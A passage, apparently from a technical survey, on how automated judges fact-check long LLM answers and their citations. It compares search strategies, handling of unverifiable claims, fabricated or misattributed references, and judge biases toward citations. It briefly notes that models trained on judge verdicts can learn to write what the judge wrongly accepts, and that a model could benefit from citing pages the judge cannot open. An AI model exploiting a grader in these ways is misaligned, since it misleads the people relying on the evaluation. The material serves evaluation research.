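| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten snippets | 16% | 0.553 | 52% | 0.705 |
| Twenty snippets | 11% | 0.539 | 43% | 0.670 |
| Passages from five pages | 9% | 0.511 | 41% | 0.656 |

Full pages gave the worst results both times, and a better-targeted second search helped far more than extra text. When given more text, GPT-4o-mini accepted more sentences that it should have flagged, perhaps because a long page is more likely to contain something that resembles the claim.

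How the passages were chosen may explain part of the difference from HalluHard. Wang and colleagues ranked passages by the words they shared with the query, while Fan and colleagues used an embedding model, which compares meanings. They also used a newer judge. The claims differed too, since HalluHard's concern details inside a particular document, which a snippet rarely shows, while many ordinary facts appear in the snippet.

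A developer could therefore use search snippets for simple facts and open the page when the claim depends on a detail, a definition or a cited document. The judge should then see selected passages instead of the whole page. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), for example, describes a checker that cuts documents into chunks of 15 sentences and keeps the five most relevant.

### When to stop searching

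SAFE runs a fixed number of searches per claim, which is more than easy claims need and may be too few for hard ones. A limit is still useful because, as Zhao and colleagues' analysis of SAFE suggests, extra results can distract the model. HalluHard's judge stops searching when the model rates the evidence as sufficient, which saves searches but depends on the model detecting gaps in the evidence.

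Some systems skip the search for claims that look easy. FaStFact has a model label each claim as it extracts it, and a definite label becomes the verdict if the model gives it a high enough probability. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) runs FaStFact with a threshold of 0.995. The checker in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* already has the documents, and saves money by having a small model accept a claim when it is more than 99% confident that a passage supports it. A larger model handles the rest. *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (2026) treats scores between 0.25 and 0.80 as uncertain, and limits its web checks to reputable scientific sites such as PubMed.

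How well a confidence threshold works depends on how well the model judges what it knows. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that their system's final verdicts were right 85% of the time when its initial confidence was high, 67% when it was medium and 80% when it was low. The system normally skipped the search for high-confidence claims, so there was usually no search to correct the roughly 15% of those verdicts that were wrong.

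The system did worst on medium-confidence claims, even though it searched for evidence on them. The researchers suggest that it writes broad queries for claims that look familiar and precise ones for claims with obscure names. Their example is the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922. He received the 1921 prize in 1922, so many pages mention both years, and a judge can easily pick the wrong one.

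Developers can also train a model to decide when to stop searching. *OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to choose after each step whether to search, open a page or give a verdict, with at most 30 searches and page visits per claim. In training, the model made several attempts at each claim and earned up to 1 point for a correct verdict and up to 0.15 for efficiency. The efficiency bonus halved for every two steps beyond the shortest successful attempt. Attempts with three steps or fewer got no bonus, so the model could not earn extra points by guessing early. OpenFC averaged 70.4% accuracy on six fact-checking benchmarks, the highest of the methods compared.

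### Faster ways to check a long answer

Searching separately for every claim makes long answers slow to check. VeriScore, for example, needs about 60 model calls and searches for an answer of 14 sentences. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reduces this number by searching once per sentence and pooling all the snippets. A single call to a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B then extracts the claims and labels each one supported or unsupported.

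VeriFastScore takes an average of 23 seconds per answer, compared with about 104 for VeriScore. The paper reports a speed-up of 6.6 times, although these averages imply about 4.5. VeriFastScore's scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80 for individual answers and 0.94 for the average scores of 12 models, so it is better suited to ranking models than to checking a particular answer. Of the claims VeriScore extracted, VeriFastScore gave the same verdict on 66% and a different one on about 18%, and it missed 15%. These correlations and percentages measure agreement with VeriScore, which also makes mistakes.

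FaStFact saves effort by extracting claims from several sentences at once and skipping the search for easy claims. Wan and colleagues tested it on 400 long answers labeled by humans, using a version of F1@K as the score.

| System | Average score | Tokens per answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human annotators | 0.792 | – |
| FaStFact | 0.780 | 5,615 |
| VeriScore | 0.899 | 22,848 |
| SAFE | 0.960 | 49,622 |

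FaStFact's average looks almost perfect partly because its errors cancelled out. It scored biographies too high (0.677 against the annotators' 0.522) and HelloBench, a set of long writing tasks, too low (0.774 against 0.889). The annotators also seem to have corrected FaStFact's list of claims instead of writing a new one, which would favour FaStFact. In the ElementCheck comparison, where it appears as FastFact, it used about 5 searches per answer, compared with VeriScore's 34, but was less accurate on the sentences both checked.

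EAVer, which Zheng and colleagues published in September 2026, trains one model to handle the whole process. The model lists the claims, groups those about the same person or thing, and rates its confidence in each claim. If it is highly confident about every claim in a group, it gives its verdicts without searching. Otherwise it searches for evidence on the group as a whole, writes a short note on what it found, and uses the note to judge all the claims in the group.

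The researchers trained it on 1,447 worked examples that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote with access to the correct labels. The table shows the results on FaStFact's human-labelled test set. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, and the number of searches is an average over two test sets.

| System | Model | Searches per answer | Macro F1 | Catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
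| SAFE | GPT-4.1 | 106.9 | 0.62 | 34% |
| VeriScore | GPT-4.1 | 19.2 | 0.61 | 50% |
| VeriFastScore | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 15.6 | 0.65 | 64% |
| EAVer | Qwen3-8B, trained | 3.1 | 0.74 | 64% |
| From memory | Qwen3-8B | 0 | 0.54 | 10% |
| From memory | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0.72 | 58% |

Training raised Qwen3-8B's catch rate from 10% to 64% with only about three searches per answer. Removing the confidence ratings nearly doubled the number of searches and lowered macro F1 by about 0.02. Much of EAVer's advantage therefore seems to come from choosing its searches well.

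Without searching, Claude Opus 4.8 scored nearly as well as EAVer and better than the older systems that did search. This fits the earlier finding that search helps stronger models less. But even EAVer marked 36% of the unsupported claims as supported. The scores are not strictly comparable, because each system extracted its own claims and was scored only on those that matched the human list. EAVer's claims matched that list much better than VeriScore's or VeriFastScore's.

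On the other test set, VeriFastScore caught slightly more unsupported claims than EAVer (62% versus 58%). VeriScore produced the labels for that set, and VeriFastScore was trained to imitate VeriScore's labels.

Cost is now a minor concern for most offline uses. Fang and Mackenzie estimate that checking an answer with five claims costs about $0.018 with FactSearch. They run their own search service, which combines results from five engines for free. The results still change as the web does, so a developer who wants to repeat a test exactly should save the pages the judge read.

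### When the search finds nothing

A search may find nothing because the claim is false and nobody has bothered to deny it, because the claim is true but obscure, because the query was poor, or because the evidence is behind a paywall or deep inside a PDF. In the leptoquark example, SAFE's explanation included a note that it had not retrieved the full text, but it still judged that the source did not support the claim.

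OpenFC's "Refuted" verdict requires evidence against the claim. "Conflicting evidence" means credible sources disagree and the judge has no good basis for choosing between them. "Not enough information" covers everything else, and Wang, Qiu and colleagues state that it does not imply the claim is false.

Many other systems use only two verdicts. SAFE, VeriScore and EAVer label a claim as supported or unsupported, which is accurate as long as readers don't take "unsupported" to mean false. BAFE, however, counts a fact as an error if neither Wikipedia nor one Google search supports it. FactSearch tends to mark claims as "not factual" when its sources conflict. Fang and Mackenzie defend this as the safer mistake, since a person can review a flagged claim but may never look at one that passed.

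An error rate can change a lot depending on whether claims with no evidence either way count as errors. Suppose a judge checks 100 claims and finds support for 70, evidence against 5, and nothing either way for 25. The error rate is 30% if those 25 count as errors and 5% if they don't.

| Treatment of the 25 undecided claims | Calculation | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as false | (5 + 25) / 100 | 30% |
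| Leave them out | 5 / 75 | 6.7% |
| Count them as true | 5 / 100 | 5% |

If the verdicts on the decided claims are right, the true error rate is between 5% and 30%. Leaving out the undecided claims gives a figure inside that range, but it assumes they are false as often as the decided ones, which is unlikely. The range can be wider. If the evidence supported 55% of the claims and contradicted 3%, a developer could report an error rate of 3% or 45%.

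The choice can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose one model writes about famous people, and the judge refutes 10 of its 100 claims and finds no evidence on 5. A second model writes about local history, and the judge refutes 3 of its 100 claims and finds no evidence on 27. The second model has the lower error rate if only refuted claims count (3% against 10%), but the higher one if undecided claims count as false (30% against 15%). Training models on the stricter score would reward them for avoiding obscure facts, including true ones.

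Finding no evidence for a claim can suggest that the claim is false if the subject is well documented. Suppose 80 of 100 claims are true and 20 are false, and a search finds nothing on half of the false ones. If the subject is well documented and the search confirms 95% of the true claims, it finds nothing on 4 true claims and 10 false ones, so 71% of the claims without evidence are false. If the subject is obscure and the search confirms only half of the true claims, it finds nothing on 40 true claims and 10 false ones, so only 20% of the claims without evidence are false.

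A judge can treat missing evidence as a sign of error only if it has searched somewhere that would almost certainly contain the evidence. For example, if an answer recommends a Python package that isn't listed in the official package index, the command to install it from there will fail. Failing to find something in an ordinary web search is much weaker evidence of an error. In one of HalluHard's legal examples, the judge found a real appeals court decision but couldn't confirm the volume and page numbers in the citation. It marked the reference as wrong, but a human annotator then confirmed that the citation was correct.

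HalluHard's instructions to the judge separate failed access from failed searches. If a page is blocked or won't load, the judge records a technical problem and does not count the claim as a hallucination. If the judge can reach its sources but can't find the cited work, it counts the claim as a hallucination. This avoids blaming the tested model for a broken website, but a model could benefit from citing pages that the judge can't open. Developers should report how often the judge can't open a cited page.

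Judges are also less reliable at telling undecided claims from refuted ones. FaStFact and human annotators agreed on 92.9% of claims when the only options were supported, not supported and irrelevant. Agreement fell to 85.3% when they also had to distinguish between refuted claims, conflicting evidence and too little evidence, and on biographies it fell from 87.5% to 68.7%. Training data may be part of the problem. Of the 4,361 worked examples in the first stage of OpenFC's training, only 282 had "not enough information" as the correct verdict, and all came from one dataset.

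Before returning "not enough information", a judge should try at least one differently worded query and open any source the answer cites. A developer can report the shares of supported, refuted and undecided claims separately, and have a person check a sample of the undecided ones. If 8 of the 25 undecided claims in the example were false, the error rate would be 13%, which is far from both 5% and 30%.

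## Checking citations: fabricated sources, misattributed claims and overstatement

When an answer cites a source, the judge knows where to look first, but it still has to check whether the source exists, whether the answer describes it correctly and whether the source supports the claim. A judge that skips the last check will pass many faulty citations, because systems that search the web mostly cite real pages and then attribute the wrong things to them.

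### The checks in order

| Step | What the checker does | Failures it can catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Extract | Lists each citation with the sentence or sentences it covers | Factual sentences without a citation |
| 2. Find | Looks up the identifier or web address, then searches for the title | Invented sources |
| 3. Compare | Matches author, title and date against the source's record | Real sources with wrong details |
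| 4. Fetch | Downloads the text | Dead links |
| 5. Locate | Searches the text for the passage about the claim | Real sources that are silent on the claim |
| 6. Decide | Compares the passage with the claim | Sources that contradict the claim or support only a weaker version of it |
| 7. Trace | Looks in the system's log for when it first opened the source | Sources added after the system had written the answer |

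An answer overstates a source when the source supports only a weaker or narrower claim. For example, a study may report that a drug helped some patients, while the answer says that the drug cures the disease.

Steps 2 and 3 cost little to run because they need no language model. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) recommends running them on the whole bibliography of every dissertation, as universities already do with plagiarism checks. For academic papers, the lookup usually starts with the DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that identifies a publication.

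The checker should record a separate result for each step, because the failures require different fixes. A dead link may only need an updated URL, while a claim that the cited source doesn't cover needs new evidence or has to be removed.

### Invented sources and wrong details

Models that answer without searching still invent many references. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. They counted a reference as fabricated if they couldn't find its title in any of four indexes. By this measure, 55.4% of the 24,518 responses contained a fabricated reference. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

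The test may be harder than ordinary use. Of the 69 passages, 50 were published with an invented reference, so there may have been no obvious real paper to cite. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, partly because it declined to give a reference 52.1% of the time. It invented 21.3% of the references it did give.

Many of the real papers came with wrong details, most often in the list of authors.

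| Model | Real paper with a working identifier | Authors correct in those references | Every detail correct, out of all responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| All 26 models | 30.9% | 51.7% | 14.9% |

Sonnet 4.5 named real papers about as often as Opus 4.6 but got the authors right far less often. The models typically gave the correct first author and made up the others. The journal and year were each right in more than 95% of these references, so a checker that compares only the first author and the year would miss most of the errors.

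Some references paired a real title with the identifier of another paper. One model gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with an identifier that led to a paper on orthodontics. A checker therefore has to do more than confirm that an identifier works. It has to compare the record the identifier leads to with the reference.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, checked 69,557 references from ten models against three databases. The models again had no access to search. The share of references without a confirmed match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures probably overstate how often the models invent sources. The matching score gives up to 60 points for the title and 20 each for the authors and the year, and a confirmed match needs 80, so a real paper with the wrong authors and year counts as hallucinated. In a follow-up check,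 8 of 75 references with low scores were real, as were 71 of 75 that narrowly missed a confirmed match.

All ten models did worse when Naser asked for recent work than when he asked for foundational work. Agreement between models was a useful sign that a reference was real, since works cited by at least three models existed 95.6% of the time, but it doesn't show that the work supports any particular claim.

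In law, newer models have not steadily improved at citing cases accurately. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT models on 92 drafting prompts. With GPT-3.5, about 25% of the case citations were invented or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.2% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o but rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, including lesser-known ones that take longer to check.

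*Hallucination Detector* (2026) cites an audit of 2.5 million published biomedical papers in which the share with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026.

### When the checker cannot find a source

A lookup can fail because the database is incomplete, even when the cited paper exists. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measures how often this misleads citation checkers. It contains 2,526 references, some correct and some with one of 14 kinds of error, from invented papers to real ones with the wrong conference. The table gives results on the benchmark's main development set.

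| Checker | Faulty references caught | Correct references flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DOI lookup only | 22% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 from memory | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 from memory | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 97% | 48% |
| Rule-based program, then Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% |

The DOI lookup caught few errors because a faulty reference can have a working DOI or none at all. Database lookups helped GPT-5.1 catch more errors but also raised its false alarm rate, because the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. Most of the models also flagged too many papers published after their training data ended.

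The combined method did much better. A rule-based program checked every reference first and passed only the uncertain ones to the language model. Kim and colleagues developed this program alongside the benchmark, so they treat its score as an upper limit.

False alarms matter a great deal when few references are faulty. Suppose a conference checks 1,000 references and 10 are faulty. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.1 with lookups would catch about 10 of them and raise 473 false alarms. The combined method would also catch about 10 and raise 37.

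The same problem occurs with legal citations. CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, had no entry for 132 of the correct citations in Liu and colleagues' test set. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 87 of these (65.9%) as faulty. GPT-5 flagged 33 (25.0%), confirmed 40 through other sources and left 33 undecided.

Mismatched bibliographic details are also weak evidence that a source is invented. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) leaves year, venue and authors out of its automatic check. A preprint and its published version often have different dates, and references may abbreviate the venue or shorten the author list. A checker can allow for these variations and still report clear errors, such as invented co-authors. Developers also have to decide which errors to count. Kim and colleagues found that excluding real papers with inaccurate details changed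 which checker ranked first.

For these reasons, a person should review any reference that the checker can't find before anyone calls it fabricated.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

Checking only that a source exists misses most errors when models cite real sources for claims they don't support. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on legal questions without internet access. For 350 of the questions, GPT-5.4 judged the legal norms that the answers cited, such as laws and rulings. It classed 53.2% of the 5,140 citations as correct, 45.2% as real norms that did not support the claim, and 1.6% as norms that do not exist.

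About 2,320 of the faulty citations were to the wrong norm and 80 were to an invented one, so even a perfect existence check would have found only about 3% of them.

One question asked which article sets out the requirements for becoming a conciliator. The answer is Article 28 of Law 2220 of 2022, but the models' average score on this question was 0.09 out of 1. A wrong answer that cited another article of the same law would pass a check that only confirms the cited article exists.

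The split between wrong and invented norms is less certain than the total number of faulty citations. A legal expert and two students checked a sample of the judge's decisions and agreed with its flag for faulty citations in 91% of cases. All the disagreements were faulty citations that the judge had missed. But the flag did not distinguish wrong norms from invented ones, and the judge may have misclassified some invented norms as real. An existence check would catch half of the faulty citations only if the judge had made this error about 1,100 times.

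GPT-5.4 cited the correct norm 90.3% of the time, and Nemotron 49B only 23.1%. GPT-5.4's score may be too high because it graded its own citations. The human check found no favouritism in its overall scores, but GPT-5.4 could still have repeated its own mistakes about particular laws when grading.

Models with web search have the same weakness, as HalluHard's separate verdicts on references and content showed. A checker therefore has to read the source. Liu and colleagues tested how well current models do this on 390 legal excerpts. Most of the errors were planted, but they follow patterns from real court filings. The table shows how often GPT-5 with search tools caught the errors.

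| Failure | Example | Catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented case | *Graham v. Nyquist*, which does not exist | Over 80% |
| Name and reference number from different cases | *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services*, with the number of *Dolberry v. Jakob* | Over 80% |
| Wrong page | Page 511 for a passage on page 514 | 52.8% |
| Altered quotation | Words attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO* that are not in the decision | 95.2% |
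| Real case that does not support the point | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, cited for a rule on defamation that it does not contain | 83.2% |

Wrong page numbers were hard to catch partly because many page numbers are available only in commercial databases. Of the opinions the models retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers.

GPT-5 caught 84.4% of all errors with search and 58.2% without it. With search, only 40.8% of its flags were right. Claude Code, a coding agent running Opus 4.8, caught fewer errors (62.8%), but 76.1% of its flags were right. The researchers had planted errors in half of the excerpts they took from briefs. In ordinary briefs, where errors are presumably rarer, both systems would probably raise more false alarms per error caught.

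In an analysis of three of the five error types, 36.7% of GPT-5's misses occurred because the model reached its 30-step limit before checking the citation. It often wasted steps by repeating a search that had already failed.

### Working links and unsupported facts

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found the widest gap between working links and supported claims. It tested 14 models as research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. A program extracted each citation, fetched the page and checked whether the link worked. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence that cited it and whether it supported the facts in that sentence. The table shows five of the models.

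| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Facts pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For all 11 frontier models, more than 94% of the links worked, but only 39% to 77% of the cited facts passed. The paper calls the share that passed "factual accuracy", but as with HalluHard's rates, a sentence that fails may still be true.

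Several of the checker's rules may also make the citations look worse than they are.

The fact check fails a sentence if the page contradicts it, if the page doesn't contain the facts, or if the judge is uncertain. Failing a sentence because the facts are missing is reasonable in a test of citations, because the source should contain what the answer attributes to it. But an uncertain verdict may only mean that the judge couldn't tell whether the page supports the sentence.

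When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the checker applies it to all the preceding uncited sentences in that passage. Writers sometimes cite a source once for a whole paragraph. But if the writer of a four-sentence paragraph meant the citation only for the last sentence, the checker may record three failures and one pass.

The checker also scores each citation separately. Suppose a sentence says that sales rose in France and fell in Spain, and cites one report on each country. Neither report supports the whole sentence, so both citations could fail even though the two reports together support it.

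Finally, the checker may not have read the whole page. The relevance check reads only the first 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. The paper gives no such limit for the fact check, but its pseudocode passes the same fetched text to both checks, so it is unclear whether the fact check also used the shortened text. If it did, it would have failed any claim whose support appeared only later on the page.

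The paper does not report how many failures each rule caused. The next table uses invented assumptions to show how much each rule could matter for GPT-5.4, which had a pass rate of 47.7%.

| Rule | Assumption | Pass rate without the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An uncertain verdict is a failure | A quarter of the failures were uncertain | 55% |
| A citation covers earlier uncited sentences | These sentences make up 40% of the checks, and 30% of them pass | 60% |
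| Each citation must support the sentence alone | 10% of the checks fail only for this reason | 58% |
| The fact check reads 5,000 characters | 10% of the checks fail only for this reason | 58% |

The effects could be larger or smaller, and they overlap, so they can't be added together. Because 76.8% of Opus 4.5's citations passed, the rules together can have lowered its score by at most about 23 points. The rules are unlikely to explain the whole gap between models, unless the models place their citations differently or cite pages of very different lengths.

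Onweller and colleagues describe 130 research questions, but the share of questions for which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests that they tested each model on only 30. They reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand but don't report how often they agreed with the judge.

In a further experiment, the pass rate fell as the agents searched more. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's pass rate dropped from 79% to 17% and Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues conclude that models struggle to combine facts from many sources. The scoring rules may have contributed, because a report that draws on more sources probably has more sentences that combine them.

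### Overstated claims

Judges agree least on whether an answer overstates its source. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro medical, economic and general questions and collected 11,943 claims that each cited a YouTube video. Three judge models compared each claim with the video's transcript, title, description and upload date.

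If the video did not support a claim, the judge had to label the reason. "Overstated" meant the claim exaggerated the certainty or scope of what the video said. "Unverifiable" meant it added specific details, such as an exact date, that were missing from the text. "Contradicted" meant the text conflicted with the claim. The judges rarely used the other labels. The table gives each label as a share of all claims on general questions, calculated from the published percentages.

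| Judge | Unsupported | Overstated | Unverifiable | Contradicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.7% | 11.3% | 5.7% | 1.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.5% | 0.7% | 4.9% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.0% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 1.1% |

The judges gave similar rates of unverifiable and contradicted claims, but GPT-5.2 marked about three times as many claims unsupported as the others did, mainly because it marked far more as overstated. In a sample of 102 claims, it flagged 12 that a human annotator accepted, so its standard may be too strict. Support checkers often disagree in this way, so a developer should report overstatement separately from other failures. The judge could also name the qualification the answer dropped, such as "in mice" or "may", so that a person can check the flag quickly.

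Outright contradictions made up only 4% to 19% of the unsupported claims, depending on the judge and the subject. In the research reports that Onweller and colleagues tested, 52% of GPT-5.4's sentences failed the fact check. If the same share of those failures were contradictions, the cited pages would contradict about 2% to 10% of all its sentences. This estimate is rough because web pages and videos may differ.

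Some of the apparent errors came from incomplete evidence. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello gave Gemini 3 Flash the videos themselves for about 1,000 claims, half of which it had previously labelled unsupported. It accepted about 125 more claims than before, equal to about a quarter of those it had rejected. A transcript can omit a figure shown on screen, so a checker should have the source in the form that the answer cites.

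### Citations added afterwards

A source can support a claim even if the system didn't use it to produce the answer. Some systems write the answer first and then look for pages that agree with it. If someone asks for the capital of Germany, a model may answer "Berlin" from memory and then cite a page that says so. The reader can use this citation to check the answer, but it is misleading about where the answer came from. A system that looks only for agreement may also overlook sources that contradict the answer.

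*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful if the system retrieved the source, the source supports the statement, and the source influenced what the system wrote. The usual support check tests only whether the source supports the statement.

To look for unfaithful citations, the researchers tested Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from retrieved documents and cite them. The model first answered questions using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took short phrases from its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", and added each to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for it. They asked the question again and looked at cases where the model repeated the phrase.

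| Passage with the added phrase | How often the model cited it for the phrase |
| --- | --- |
| From a random document | 12% |
| Relevant, but not cited before | 57% |
| Cited before for something else | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues added a phrase to passages, and Command R+ cited 57% of the altered passages. This shows that the model often cited a passage because it contained the right words. It can't show whether the answer came from memory, since the model may have treated the added phrase as evidence. It also doesn't support their conclusion that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful, because ordinary citations may be faithful more often.

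A more direct test is to change the relevant fact in the cited passage and ask the model the same question again. If the model gives the same answer and still cites the altered passage, the passage probably did not determine the answer. Wallat and colleagues proposed this test but did not run it.

A log of the system's searches gives simpler evidence. If the system first opened a page after writing the sentence, it added the citation afterwards. If it opened the page earlier, the page may have influenced the sentence, but the log can't prove this. A judge that only needs to know whether a claim has support can skip this check. The check matters more when people treat citations as a record of how the system reached its answer, as they might when reviewing medical or legal advice.

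### Where research agents introduce citation errors

Logs can also help developers find the cause of an error. Research agents often pass information through several stages, and each stage can distort a fact or lose a citation. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces faulty sentences in a final report to the stage that introduced the error.

They begin with the stage that wrote the report and compare the sentence with the material that this stage received. A sentence can go wrong in four ways:

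- The material does not support it.
- It relies on material that had no citation.
- It has no citation, although the material did.
- It cites only some of the sources it needs.

If the sentence passes, they repeat the test on the stage that supplied its material, until they find an error or reach an original web page. The test reads pages from the agent's log instead of downloading them again, which avoids problems with paywalls and pages that have changed. It also discards any cited URL the agent never retrieved.

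Hirsch and colleagues applied this method to three open-source research agents on 20 questions. The cited sources supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation in Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% in MS-Agent and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit. The table shows the results for the main stages of AI-Q.

| Stage | Faulty outputs, compared with the material received | Share of errors in the final report |
| --- | --- | --- |
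| Extracts from single pages | 3.8% | – |
| Summaries of several pages | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| Research notes | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Final report | 30.9% | 84.7% |

The research notes had the highest error rate, but most errors in the final report began when AI-Q wrote the report. This is partly because much of the material in the notes never reaches the report. The method also works backwards and stops at the first error it finds, so if a sentence went wrong at more than one stage, it attributes the error to the last of those stages.

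About 30% of the errors from AI-Q's last stage were statements that the material did not support, and the rest were problems with citations. In TrajectoryKit, which uses a much smaller model, 95% of the errors in the final reports were unsupported statements, often an invented statistic attached to a real source. Better handling of citations would therefore help AI-Q much more than TrajectoryKit.

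The automatic tracing can also be wrong. On 50 sentences, it chose the same label as human annotators 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62.

Hirsch and colleagues then tested two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One added an instruction to the last stage not to use uncited information. The other replaced the research notes with extracts from the pages the notes cited. Each change raised the share of sentences with adequate support from about 65% to 70% without lowering the quality of the reports. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so gains of this size could be due to chance. The share of citations that supported their sentences rose from 88% to 91% with the instruction and to 94% with the extracts.

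## What can still mislead a judge that checks

A judge with search and a good citation checker can still go wrong. A citation may sway the judge before it has looked anything up, a page that supports a claim may be a poor source for it, and the judge may make up the reasons it gives. These errors do more damage when a developer trains a model on the judge's verdicts, because the model learns to write whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

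### Citations that make an answer look reliable

Invented citations can change a judge's verdict. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested six judges on 150 pairs of answers, with and without an invented book citation that a language model added to one answer in each pair. A judge that ignored the citation would pick the same answer both times. But judges sometimes choose differently when they see the same pair twice, so the table also shows how often each judge repeated its choice on unaltered pairs.

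| Judge | Same choice, nothing changed | Same choice, citation added | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 |

On 150 pairs, five percentage points is seven or eight verdicts, so the smaller differences could be chance. The figures also include changes in both directions, so they don't show how many of the changed verdicts favoured the answer with the citation. Invented web addresses had less effect than invented books or quotations.

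Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) found in *Style Outweighs Substance* that references can also count against an answer. They added references to a small Llama model's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the model's score fell by 49% when the references came at the end and by 48% when they were spread through the text. The judge often called the references unnecessary. Some of them had little to do with the answer, and the benchmark's standard instructions ask for concise answers in which every part is relevant, so the judge may have been following its instructions.

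Both studies tested pairwise grading. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) instead had seven models assess single statements from memory. This resembles the step in which a judge rules on one claim, although there was no answer from another system to grade. The statements, some true and some false, covered general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Each had a real citation, an invented one or no citation. Another model, Qwen3-8B, had the correct labels and marked the responses as right or wrong.

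Invented citations made all seven models reject true statements more often.

| Model | Errors on true statements with an invented citation | Increase over no citation (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 37.3% | 19.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | 10.2 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | 3.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | 3.2 |

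Most of the effect came from having a citation, whether real or invented. For GPT-5.4 mini, real citations raised the error rate by 15.6 points, and invented ones raised it by only about 4 points more. The journal's prestige made almost no difference.

With an invented citation, Llama, Claude and GPT-5.4 mini accepted fewer false statements than before, Phi-4 and the two Gemma models accepted more, and DeepSeek barely changed. The first three models therefore became more likely to reject a statement whether or not it was true. In a judge, this would raise both the catch rate and the false alarm rate.

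Some of the rejections may have been reasonable. A model that rejects a true statement attributed to a nonexistent paper may be objecting to the attribution, but the marking counts this as an error. Error rates were highest on general knowledge statements, reaching 78% for Llama. Even the "real" citations for these statements came from other subjects and did not support them.

The three studies differ in the task, the instructions, the number of references and the models, which may explain why their results conflict. A developer can't assume that citations always raise an answer's grade, and can't correct for their effect with a fixed adjustment. None of the models could look up the citations, so the size of the effect on a judge that checks them is unknown.

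A judge may be swayed by the mere presence of a citation if its explanation mentions the citation but not what the source contains, such as "Answer B is more credible because it cites a textbook". A more reliable test is to grade the same answers with and without their citations and count how many verdicts change. If many do, the judge can assess whether each claim is true with the citations removed, while a separate checker looks up the sources.

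### Real sources of the wrong kind

A cited page can exist, say exactly what the answer attributes to it, and still be a poor reason to believe the claim. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) call real citations that mislead "verified misguidance", which is also the title of their paper, *Verified Misguidance*. They asked ten models with web search 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities and examined 761,495 of the resulting citations for three kinds of failure.

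| Failure | Example | Share of citations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The answer distorts the source | The source does not contain the claim | 30.6% |
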